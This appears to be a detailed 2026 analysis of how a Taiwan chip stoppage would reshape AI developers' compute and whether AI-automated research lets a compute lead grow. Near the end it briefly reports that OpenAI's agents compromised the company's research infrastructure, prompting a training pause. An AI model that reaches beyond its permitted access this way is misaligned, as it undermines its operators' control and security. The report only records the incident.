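The stoppage would outlast the crisis. Factories that sat idle during a blockade could take months to resume exports, and a war could damage them, cut off their utilities or keep engineers away. Bloomberg Economics estimates, using 2024 data, that losing Taiwan would remove 62% of the world's cutting-edge logic chip capacity. AI developers would lose a larger share of their supply because they rely on TSMC for nearly all their processors.

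### What other countries could make

South Korea makes most of the world's HBM, so memory could pile up without processors to use it. But SK hynix relies on TSMC for help with the base die in HBM4. If TSMC makes those dies in Taiwan, SK hynix could keep making HBM4 only until its stock of them ran out. Bloomberg Economics also assumes that South Korean ports would lose capacity in a war, so Korea might be unable to export all the memory it makes.

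Arizona is the main alternative source of TSMC's wafers. These are the relevant plants there:

| Plant | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC's first factory | 4-nanometer wafers | In volume production since late 2024 |
| TSMC's second factory | 3-nanometer wafers | Volume production due in the second half of 2027 |
| TSMC's third factory | 2-nanometer and more advanced wafers | Due by the end of the decade |
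| Amkor's plant | Advanced packaging | Due to start in early 2028 |
| TSMC's first packaging plant | Advanced packaging | Early construction, due by 2029 |

The dates for the wafer factories come from *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (GeekRadar, 2026). Amkor's date comes from *TSMC-Amkor Deal Connects More of Arizona’s Chip Supply Chain* (In Business Phoenix), and the date for TSMC's packaging plant comes from *TSMC Unveils New A13 Process Node and CoWoS Roadmap* (Brown, 2026).

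TSMC's Arizona wafers could replace a substantial share of AI chip designers' supply if they were allocated to AI chips. The four largest AI chip designers used about 12% of the world's 3.2 to 3.5 million advanced wafers for their 2025 chips, or roughly 33,000 a month. TSMC says its Arizona campus will produce tens of thousands of wafers a month. If AI designers got 10,000 a month from the first factory, that could replace about 30% of what they used for their 2025 chips. TSMC would have to take those wafers from other customers. Apple alone is getting more than 100 million chips from the factory in 2026, according to GeekRadar.

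Until the second Arizona factory opens, production there could help Nvidia more than Google or Amazon. The first factory uses the same generation of process as Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, while Nvidia's Rubin, Google's newest TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3 all need 3-nanometer wafers. Nvidia could go back to making Blackwell. Google and Amazon could try to revive older 5-nanometer designs, but a designer has to test and approve its chips on a new production line before selling them.

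Packaging is the larger gap. TrendForce reported in June 2026 that many chips made in Arizona still have to go back to Asia for advanced packaging. ASE and SPIL, which handle some of TSMC's packaging overflow, are Taiwanese, so a blockade would probably stop them too. Amkor and Intel could do some of the work elsewhere, but Intel's process doesn't suit chips designed for CoWoS without changes. A stoppage before 2028 could therefore leave Arizona with processor dies that nobody could turn into finished AI chips in large numbers.

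Substrates and servers would be easier to replace, but replacing them would still take time. Nvidia is paying for a large expansion of substrate production at Kinsus in Taoyuan, Taiwan, which increases its exposure to a disruption there. It also buys substrates from Samsung Electro-Mechanics in South Korea. Foxconn, the Taiwanese company that assembles many of Nvidia's servers, has factories in several countries, but they would soon have no new chips to install.

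Arizona will offer more protection in the 2030s. Once TSMC finishes all the factories it has announced there, the state should have about 30% of the company's capacity for 2-nanometer and more advanced chips, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona*. TSMC could then keep supplying almost a third of its most advanced wafers during a blockade, provided it had enough packaging capacity for them.

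### Why a stoppage might freeze the ranking

The argument that a stoppage would keep developers where they are has three steps:

1. Almost no new chips arrive, so the world's total compute stops growing.
2. Each developer keeps the chips it already uses.
3. The ratio of one developer's compute to another's therefore stays the same.

If this had happened at the end of 2025, OpenAI would have kept about 1.1 times as much compute as DeepMind, 1.5 times as much as Anthropic and 2.7 times as much as SpaceXAI.

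A freeze would preserve the ranking on the day it began, so its date would matter a great deal. If it had begun a year earlier, DeepMind would have stayed slightly ahead of OpenAI, and OpenAI would have kept 1.84 times as much compute as Anthropic, which caught up the most during the year that followed.

Anthropic would also lose heavily from a stoppage in early 2027, because its large deliveries of Google's TPUs are due to start that year. Anthropic pays for most of its new capacity only as the capacity arrives, so it wouldn't owe rent on chips that TSMC never made, but it would lose its planned growth. OpenAI would lose most of its own Jalapeño chips.

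Many chips have already left the factory but are not yet in use, so the first step of the argument isn't quite true. By the end of 2025, suppliers had sold about 20 million H100e, of which between 12 and 16 million were running. Installing the rest would have increased the world's working compute by 25 to 67%, even if TSMC had not shipped another chip. However, some of the uninstalled chips could still have been with server makers in Taiwan or waiting for parts from there.

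Google and Meta had large numbers of uninstalled chips of their own. Epoch AI's middle estimates are that Google was running 3.42 million of the 4.98 million H100e it owned, and Meta 1.72 million of its 2.31 million. Installing the rest would have given Google 46% more working compute and Meta 34% more. Any gains for OpenAI and Anthropic would have depended on how many uninstalled chips their cloud suppliers had and which customers the suppliers had promised them to.

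### How Google and Meta could move ahead

The second step fails if a parent company gives its AI lab chips that other parts of the business were using. DeepMind had an estimated 1.58 million H100e at the end of 2025, less than half of what Google had running. The rest was divided roughly as follows:

- Google's other internal uses, such as search and advertising, had about 740,000 H100e.
- Cloud customers and cloud services that don't run DeepMind's models had about 1.1 million H100e.

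If Google had given DeepMind everything in the first group, DeepMind would have had 2.3 million H100e, 1.3 times as much as OpenAI. If it had added everything in the second, DeepMind would have had 3.4 million, almost twice OpenAI's total. Google wouldn't go that far, since it would have to shut down profitable services and break its promises to customers. But moving only about 160,000 H100e, or 5% of Google's running compute, would have been enough to bring DeepMind level with OpenAI.

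Google could widen DeepMind's lead over Anthropic by taking back chips it rents to Anthropic. If it had moved 300,000 H100e from Anthropic to DeepMind at the end of 2025, DeepMind's total would have risen to 1.88 million and Anthropic's would have fallen to 890,000. DeepMind would then have had 2.1 times as much compute as Anthropic, up from 1.3 times. Google's contracts with Anthropic and its stake in the company make this unlikely in normal times. But in a long stoppage, Google couldn't buy chips to replace the ones it rents out, so it would have more reason to take them back.

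Meta could do something similar on a smaller scale. Its frontier lab had about 1 million H100e, including a small amount of rented compute. With all of Meta's running chips, the lab would have had 1.8 million, slightly more than OpenAI. But most of the other chips run the recommender systems behind Meta's advertising business, which brings in more than $200 billion a year and funds its AI work. Meta would have to decide whether a better AI model was worth weakening that business.

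SpaceXAI could not have gained this way at the end of 2025, because it was already using all of SpaceX's AI chips. Since then, SpaceX has agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1 (about 280,000 H100e) and part of Colossus 2. It has also agreed to rent Google about another 280,000 H100e. Epoch AI also mentions a smaller deal with the startup Reflection AI, worth $150 million a month. If Taiwan's chip production stopped, SpaceX could end the two large rentals and give all that compute to SpaceXAI.

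### What would protect OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so their positions would depend on their contracts. OpenAI's position looks fairly secure. Its capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. If the added capacity came with typical five-year contracts, OpenAI can keep it until at least 2029. A one-year blockade starting in 2027 would end before many of these contracts did.

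Anthropic is more exposed because SpaceX, which probably supplies about a fifth of its capacity, can end the rental on 90 days' notice from early 2027. In a stoppage, every other developer would also be looking for spare chips.

SpaceX might prefer to keep renting out its chips and charge more, because if a stoppage doubled rents, using a chip for Grok would cost the company twice as much in lost rent. This would help whichever developer could pay the most. Developers with long fixed-price contracts would keep their existing compute at the old price, while those that relied partly on short-term rentals, as Anthropic did in 2026, would have to pay the new price for those rentals.

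Contracts wouldn't stop developers from competing for the many chips that none of the five was using. OpenAI or Anthropic could outbid smaller AI companies when a cloud company's contract with a customer expires, or pay the customer to leave early.

OpenAI and Anthropic have relied on investors and lenders to pay for their growth, so they might have trouble raising money in a financial crash. Bloomberg Economics warns that a Taiwan crisis could cause a larger crash than it modeled, because American markets and corporate investment depend heavily on optimism about AI. Google and Meta have profits from other businesses, although a deep recession would reduce those too. A crash would therefore tend to favor Google DeepMind and Meta's lab, unless customers valued scarce AI services enough to keep OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue growing.

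The US government might also decide who got compute. A war over Taiwan would be a much stronger reason to use the Defense Production Act than the shortages of 2026. Many of the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic rent belong to American cloud companies, which the government could order to serve military customers first.

Suppose an order under the act took 20% of Anthropic's end-2025 compute and gave it to a military project run by OpenAI, which could also use it for its own models. Anthropic would have had about 950,000 H100e and OpenAI 1.98 million, so OpenAI would have had 2.1 times as much compute as Anthropic instead of 1.5 times. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon makes it a less likely choice for such a project.

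The government could have even more influence over the few new chips still made outside Taiwan. The world added about 10.7 million H100e in 2025. If factories outside Taiwan could sustain 5% of that, they would produce about 530,000 H100e a year. Sharing these equally among developers would hardly change the ranking, but if they all went to Anthropic, it would draw level with OpenAI within a year.

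### Slower changes

Chip failures would matter more over time because nobody could replace the broken chips. If every developer lost 5% of its chips a year, the ratios between them would stay the same. If OpenAI lost 3% a year and Anthropic lost 8%, OpenAI's lead would grow from 1.46 times to 1.63 times in two years. Loss rates could differ that much if one company had older chips or fewer spare parts. A parent company could move that much compute to its lab in weeks.

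With total compute nearly fixed, developers would make progress mainly by using their existing chips more efficiently. If better methods let a developer train an equally good model with a third as much compute after a year, OpenAI's end-2025 compute lead over Anthropic would equal about four months of progress, and its lead over SpaceXAI about 11 months. A developer with less compute could catch up by finding better methods first, provided it kept them secret. If methods spread quickly, they would help everyone and leave the ranking unchanged.

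Each developer could also shift chips from serving customers to research and training. OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training in 2025. It could nearly double that share by serving no customers, but it would lose the revenue that pays for the compute it rents. DeepMind could cut back its services with less financial risk because Google has other income.

### China's position

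China's own factories would give it limited protection during a stoppage. Bloomberg Economics assumes that in a war, advanced electronics production would fall by 75% outside China, while Chinese manufacturers would face a 30% shortage of chips. Huawei gets its chips mainly from SMIC, so it could still get some without Taiwan.

Memory would limit how many AI chips Huawei could make. About two-thirds of those it was expected to make in 2026 use Chinese HBM or no HBM. At about 0.5 H100e each, they would provide roughly 500,000 H100e a year. That is less than a third of what OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025, so China would need many years to catch up with the American developers' existing chips. But the gap would be shrinking, whereas in normal times Nvidia's much larger output widens it every year.

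Chinese developers would probably lose ground at first. In 2026 they were renting computing power abroad equivalent to about 1 million Nvidia H100 chips, and the United States would almost certainly try to end that access in a war. Huawei would need about two years of production to replace it.

Control of Taiwan wouldn't necessarily give China TSMC's output. Fighting could damage the factories, which also need a steady supply of foreign machines, parts and materials. Bloomberg Economics suggests that the US might extend its export controls to Taiwan if China took over the island's chip industry, even peacefully.

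## Whether a small lead in computing power grows once AI does the research

Even if shared suppliers hold the ratio between two developers' computing power steady, their models may not stay level. A developer with slightly more compute might use AI to improve its methods slightly faster, and the better methods might then speed up further improvements. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that this is how "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

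### Why compute would matter more

When people do the research, they think of ideas and write the code, and compute mainly runs their experiments. Two developers with equally good staff can produce the same number of ideas even if one has more chips. If AI does the thinking, compute also determines how many researchers a developer has. A developer with twice as many chips can then run twice as many experiments and twice as many copies of the AI that designs them.

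*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. OpenAI had an estimated 1.46 times as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025. If the two had equal human staff and used the same share of their chips for research, OpenAI would progress about 1.19 times as fast (1.46^0.45). If AI did all the work, OpenAI's lead would apply to labor as well as research compute, and OpenAI would progress 1.46 times as fast.

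That formula assumes that doubling both inputs doubles progress. Growth models usually assume a smaller gain.

### The growth model

The standard model describes a developer's software with one number, A, which is the amount of useful AI work it gets from a unit of compute. A improves at this rate, where R is the research input:

growth rate of A = A^(−β) × R^λ

The exponent λ (lambda) reflects wasted effort when many researchers work in parallel. If λ is 0.5, four times as much research only doubles the growth rate. The exponent β (beta) reflects how much harder improvements become to find. If β is 0.5, software that is four times as good improves half as fast for the same amount of research.

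Once AI does the research, the research input equals A × C, where C is the developer's compute. Substituting this for R gives:

growth rate of A = C^λ × A^(λ − β)

Once AI does the research, better software provides more research labor, but it is also harder to improve. If the effect of the additional labor (λ) is greater than the effect of the increasing difficulty (β), growth keeps speeding up, even on a fixed number of chips. If λ is smaller, growth slows down.

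Suppose two developers start with equal software, but one has 1.46 times as much compute. If λ is 0.5, the developer with more compute passes through each level of A about 1.21 times as fast as its rival (1.46^0.5). A level that it reaches in 12 months takes the rival about 14.5 months. After three years, the rival is about six months behind, whatever the value of β.

What those six months are worth depends heavily on β. The table shows how many times as good the leader's software is, if it starts by improving at a rate that would triple it in a year:

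| | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | 1.13 | 1.21 | 1.29 |
| After 2 years | 1.21 | 1.46 | 2.14 |
| After 3 years | 1.25 | 1.77 | 10.7 |
| Later | Levels off at 1.46 | Keeps growing | Runs away in the fourth year |

The gap stays small when λ is below β, as in the first column. When λ is above β, as in the last column, the leader's software becomes infinitely good after about 3.6 years, though real software would reach some limit first. The rival would reach the same limit about nine months after the leader, and the gap would close unless the leader had used those months to gain another kind of advantage.

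A head start in software can outweigh a lead in chips. With β at 0.25, a developer whose software was more than 2.1 times as good as a rival's would improve faster, even if the rival had 1.46 times as much compute. If software becomes three times as good every year, a 2.1-fold lead is a head start of about eight months.

If one developer had 15% of the world's compute and another had 20%, the two ends of the range in AI 2027's compute forecast, the larger would have 1.33 times as much as the smaller. With λ at 0.5, it would progress about 15% faster, so a noticeable gap could open within a few years even in a fairly level industry.

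### Estimates of whether growth would speed up

Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, has published the most detailed case that a small lead in computing power would grow. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) look at how much past research effort has improved AI algorithms. They conclude that the feedback from better software could outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements, which in the model means that λ could exceed β. They also think there are possible ways around the months it takes to train a new model and the cost of experiments.

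Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulate AI progress after AI has fully automated AI research. In their model, compute stays constant and research labor grows in proportion to software quality. They attribute half of recent AI progress to better software and half to more compute, so without new chips, software has to improve twice as fast to keep overall progress at its old pace. The result depends on how much automation speeds up research at first, how quickly returns diminish and how far the software is from its limits. They think there is about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress would happen in less than one year.

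Other researchers are less sure about the exponents λ and β. According to Whitfill and Wu, a 2024 analysis by Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI found that λ might exceed β, but its results were mixed across fields. Because research effort and software quality have both risen steadily, many pairs of values fit the historical data.

Two newer models split the feedback into parts. In one, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), better algorithms help produce further improvements both directly and by making AI more capable. Shortages of human labor, or of compute for experiments, training or running AI researchers, can weaken the second effect.

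*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates progress that makes AI researchers cheaper to run from progress that lets them do more kinds of work. The distinction matters because research tasks depend on one another. If tasks must be done in sequence and people still do 10% of the work, research can speed up at most tenfold, even if everything else becomes instantaneous and however many chips a developer has. If a more capable model halves the human part to 5%, the limit rises to twentyfold. While people are the bottleneck, a lead in compute would therefore help mainly by letting a developer train a more capable model. The paper leaves out the compute that experiments need, which is the main subject of dispute.

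### Whether experiments hold AI researchers back

Skeptics of an intelligence explosion argue that each idea has to be tested, and that tests on large models use many chips. A developer with a million AI researchers could still have to wait for the results.

Whitfill and Wu express this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily labor can replace experiments. In the notation used above, growth speeds up without limit under these conditions:

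| Value of σ | What it means | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Better thinking can replace experiments | λ > β |
| Exactly 1 | Each can partly replace the other | λ × (1 − compute's weight) > β |
| Below 1 | A lack of experiments caps progress | β < 0 |

With Greenblatt's weight of 0.45 for compute and λ at 0.5, the middle condition requires β to be below 0.275. A negative β would mean that ideas get easier to find, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible because a fixed number of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion.

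One estimate of σ, which measures how easily compute and labor can replace each other, uses data on wages, staff numbers, compute prices and compute use at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. If companies use much more compute per employee when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, compute and labor can probably replace each other. This method gave a σ of 2.58, which favors an intelligence explosion.

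They then counted experiments instead of raw compute, assuming that a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as a frontier training run. Compute had become cheaper, but frontier models had grown so fast that each experiment cost more. Companies still shifted spending from staff to compute, which suggests that they couldn't do without the experiments. This version gave a σ of −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that additional researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

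The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also lacked figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. That assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments in advance, which makes the second estimate especially weak.

Eth and Davidson reply to the skeptics that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so the same chips can test more ideas as software improves. That works if the experiments stay the same size, but the gain disappears if they have to match the scale of frontier models, because a developer will use the same improvements to train a better frontier model. A cluster that could run three frontier-sized experiments before the improvement can still run only three afterward.

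Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If experiments at a thousandth of frontier scale were as informative as full-sized ones, a developer could run a thousand times as many. Whitfill and Wu point out that such a fixed advantage doesn't change their conditions. To change them, the advantage would have to keep growing, for example because AI became better than people at predicting how a method will work in a larger model.

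A compute bottleneck would make an explosion less likely, but it wouldn't remove the leader's advantage. If both developers split their chips between AI researchers and experiments in the same way, the one with 1.46 times as much compute has 1.46 times as much of each. When their software is equally good, the leader's still improves 1.21 times as fast. But if experiments are the limit, with λ at 0.5 and β at 0.25, the gap in software levels off at about 2.1 times instead of continuing to widen.

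The leader could even lose its advantage in finding better methods if every experiment has to be run at frontier scale. If it uses its extra chips to train a model 1.46 times as large, each experiment also needs 1.46 times as much compute, so it can run no more experiments than its rival.

### OpenAI's figures on its own research

OpenAI and Anthropic have reported that AI does a growing part of their research. The table compares OpenAI's figures for October 2026, from its *Research acceleration* (2026), with earlier ones. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarizes the October figures.

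| | Earlier | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% |
| Success on tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% |
| Median researcher's daily use of agents, at list prices | More than $600 (mid-August) | $2,400 |
| Agent workdays for each researcher's workday | 3.1 (mid-August) | 5.7 |

The success rates cover tasks that agents finished without anyone stepping in. Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so some of the improvement may come from better choices of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the coding tasks for the software that serves models.

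People still supplied most of the judgment. Researchers complained about the agents' taste in research and credited humans with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said OpenAI's coding agent had helped generate key insights about training. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

The AI researchers probably used only a small part of OpenAI's compute. If 2,000 people each used $2,400 of AI every day, the total would be about $1.75 billion a year, or 3.5% of the $50 billion that OpenAI expected to spend on compute in 2026. A few very heavy users, at up to $23,000 a day, would raise the total, but these figures are based on list prices, which exceed OpenAI's own computing costs. The company could therefore run several times as many agents without buying more chips, but would have much more trouble running several times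 as many experiments.

OpenAI's September report *Research acceleration* (2026) described compute as a limit that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, though OpenAI noted that its supply of compute had also grown. By November the number had nearly leveled off while use of agents kept rising steeply, according to a forum user's reading of OpenAI's charts (Grendel1209, *Grendel1209's Shortform*, 2026). A shortage of compute for experiments would produce this pattern. The pattern could also mean that researchers were choosing their experiments better, or that agents were producing a lot of work of little value.

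One episode suggests that OpenAI has little research compute to spare. On August 7 the company restricted work on Astra because of the model's possible hacking abilities. Within a week, the number of chips assigned to one kind of training for Astra-class models fell by 59%. About 85% of the freed capacity went to other models.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence that automation speeds up progress comes from METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes how its staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. They tracked Anthropic's scores on an index that combines many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), these scores had risen 1.9 times as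 fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If a developer kept up that pace for a year while a rival stayed at the old one, it would gain about 11 months on the rival, measured at the old pace.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But the benchmarks consist mostly of tasks with clear answers. Other ways of analyzing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic had METR's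 analysis of the bottlenecks removed, so outsiders can't check the part most relevant to the dispute about experiments.

Research activity at OpenAI and Anthropic has grown much faster than progress. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the median OpenAI researcher's AI produced more than 50 times as much output in June 2026 as in November 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

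Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how a large gain for researchers could produce only a doubling of progress:

1. Progress depends on training compute as well as on methods. To double the overall pace while compute grows as before, methods have to improve roughly two to three times as fast.
2. Finding methods takes both labor and experiments. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments grows no faster than before, labor has to increase by the square of that speed-up, or four to nine times.
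3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the necessary increase to perhaps ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally put their own gain at about 12 times, which fits the estimate surprisingly well. Cotra stresses that all these numbers are very uncertain.

Tadepalli questions the assumption in the second step, because a company whose researchers suddenly become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling research compute makes software progress 1.37 times as fast even if labor doesn't change. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share of the acceleration then falls from 80% to less than half. This doesn't contradict METR's finding about training compute, because a company can expand its experiments without making its main training runs larger. If Tadepalli is right, a rival with an equally good model would also need more chips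 for experiments to match Anthropic's pace, and the shortages would make those hard to get quickly.

Another explanation gives automation little part. In a November 2026 addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the pseudonymous commentator nostalgebraist pointed out that OpenAI's pace of progress also roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length. Anthropic had no such jump until late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may simply have been catching up, benefiting from the same method about a year later.

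Forecasters disagree about how these results compare with AI 2027, a scenario in which AI soon automates its own development. Mowshowitz thinks the measured speed-up is several months ahead of the scenario. But Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that the task length forecast in AI 2027 is over 100 times what agents reliably complete inside OpenAI and Google. Both can be right, because benchmark scores can rise quickly while AI still struggles with long, messy projects.

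### What would let a rival catch up

In the model, each developer finds every improvement itself, but in practice rivals copy one another. A developer that learned each new method three months after the leader found it could never fall more than three months behind, however few chips it had. In the example where the leader has 1.46 times as much compute, the lag would reach three months after about 17 months and then stop growing. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the American leaders on far less compute, partly by training their models on the leaders' outputs.

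A constant delay in copying gives the leader a larger advantage as progress speeds up. With λ at 0.5 and β at 0.25, a three-month delay makes the leader's software 1.4 times as good as the follower's at the end of the first year and 3.7 times as good at the end of the third. The follower would have to copy faster over time to keep the gap from widening.

Researchers who change companies take their knowledge of methods with them. When Meta decided to catch up in 2025, Mark Zuckerberg offered top researchers enormous pay packages, according to Epoch AI. Recruits can't bring their former employer's chips, but they may know which experiments failed, so the new employer can avoid repeating them. Stealing the leader's model would help a rival even more, because the rival could immediately use it to do AI research on its own chips.

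Serving customers also uses compute that could go to research. OpenAI had roughly 900,000 H100e for research and training at the end of 2025. If Anthropic devoted 60% of its compute to the same purposes, it had about 710,000. OpenAI would then have had about 1.26 times as much research compute as Anthropic, instead of 1.46 times, and Anthropic would need about 13.5 months, instead of 14.5, to reach a level OpenAI reached in 12. A leader with many users has to divide its compute between serving them and improving its models, and if it neglects them it loses the revenue that pays for its chips.

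Safety problems can also slow a leader while rivals without them keep going, since the most capable models are likely to cause such problems first. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026, after its agents compromised the company's research infrastructure.

### What would help a leader pull away

Developers already try to keep their methods secret from one another. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and said it wanted to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

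Keeping the best models private also hinders copying, because a rival can't collect answers from a model it can't use. Mink suggests in The Rundown AI that early access to strong models, and the budget to run them at scale, may give frontier developers an advantage. A developer that used its best model only for research would have better automated researchers than anyone else. But it would give up the income from selling that model, so secrecy works best for companies with other income, such as Google.

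Revenue is the most direct way to turn better software into more compute. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes a cycle in which better models bring in more money, which buys more compute for the next models. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI forecast internally that it would have "low double-digit" gigawatts of capacity in 2027, at least five times what it had at the end of 2025.

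So far this cycle has helped the developer with less compute. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue in 2026, and earning more from each chip let it bid for more chips. If a software lead kept raising one developer's earnings per chip, rivals could no longer afford to match its bids, and the main reason to expect them to keep their share of the supply would disappear.

The leader could also use AI to design better chips. AI could shorten the design stage, which took about 16 months for OpenAI's Jalapeño, but the finished design would still have to wait for wafers, packaging and memory.

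Both routes from better software to more compute therefore take time. The HBM for 2027 is already sold, so a developer that pulled ahead that year would struggle to get many more chips made before 2028, though it could rent some from others, as Anthropic did from SpaceX. In the example with β at 0.25, the leader's software becomes more than twice as good as its rival's in two years with no change in either developer's chips, so a shared chip shortage would not prevent this.
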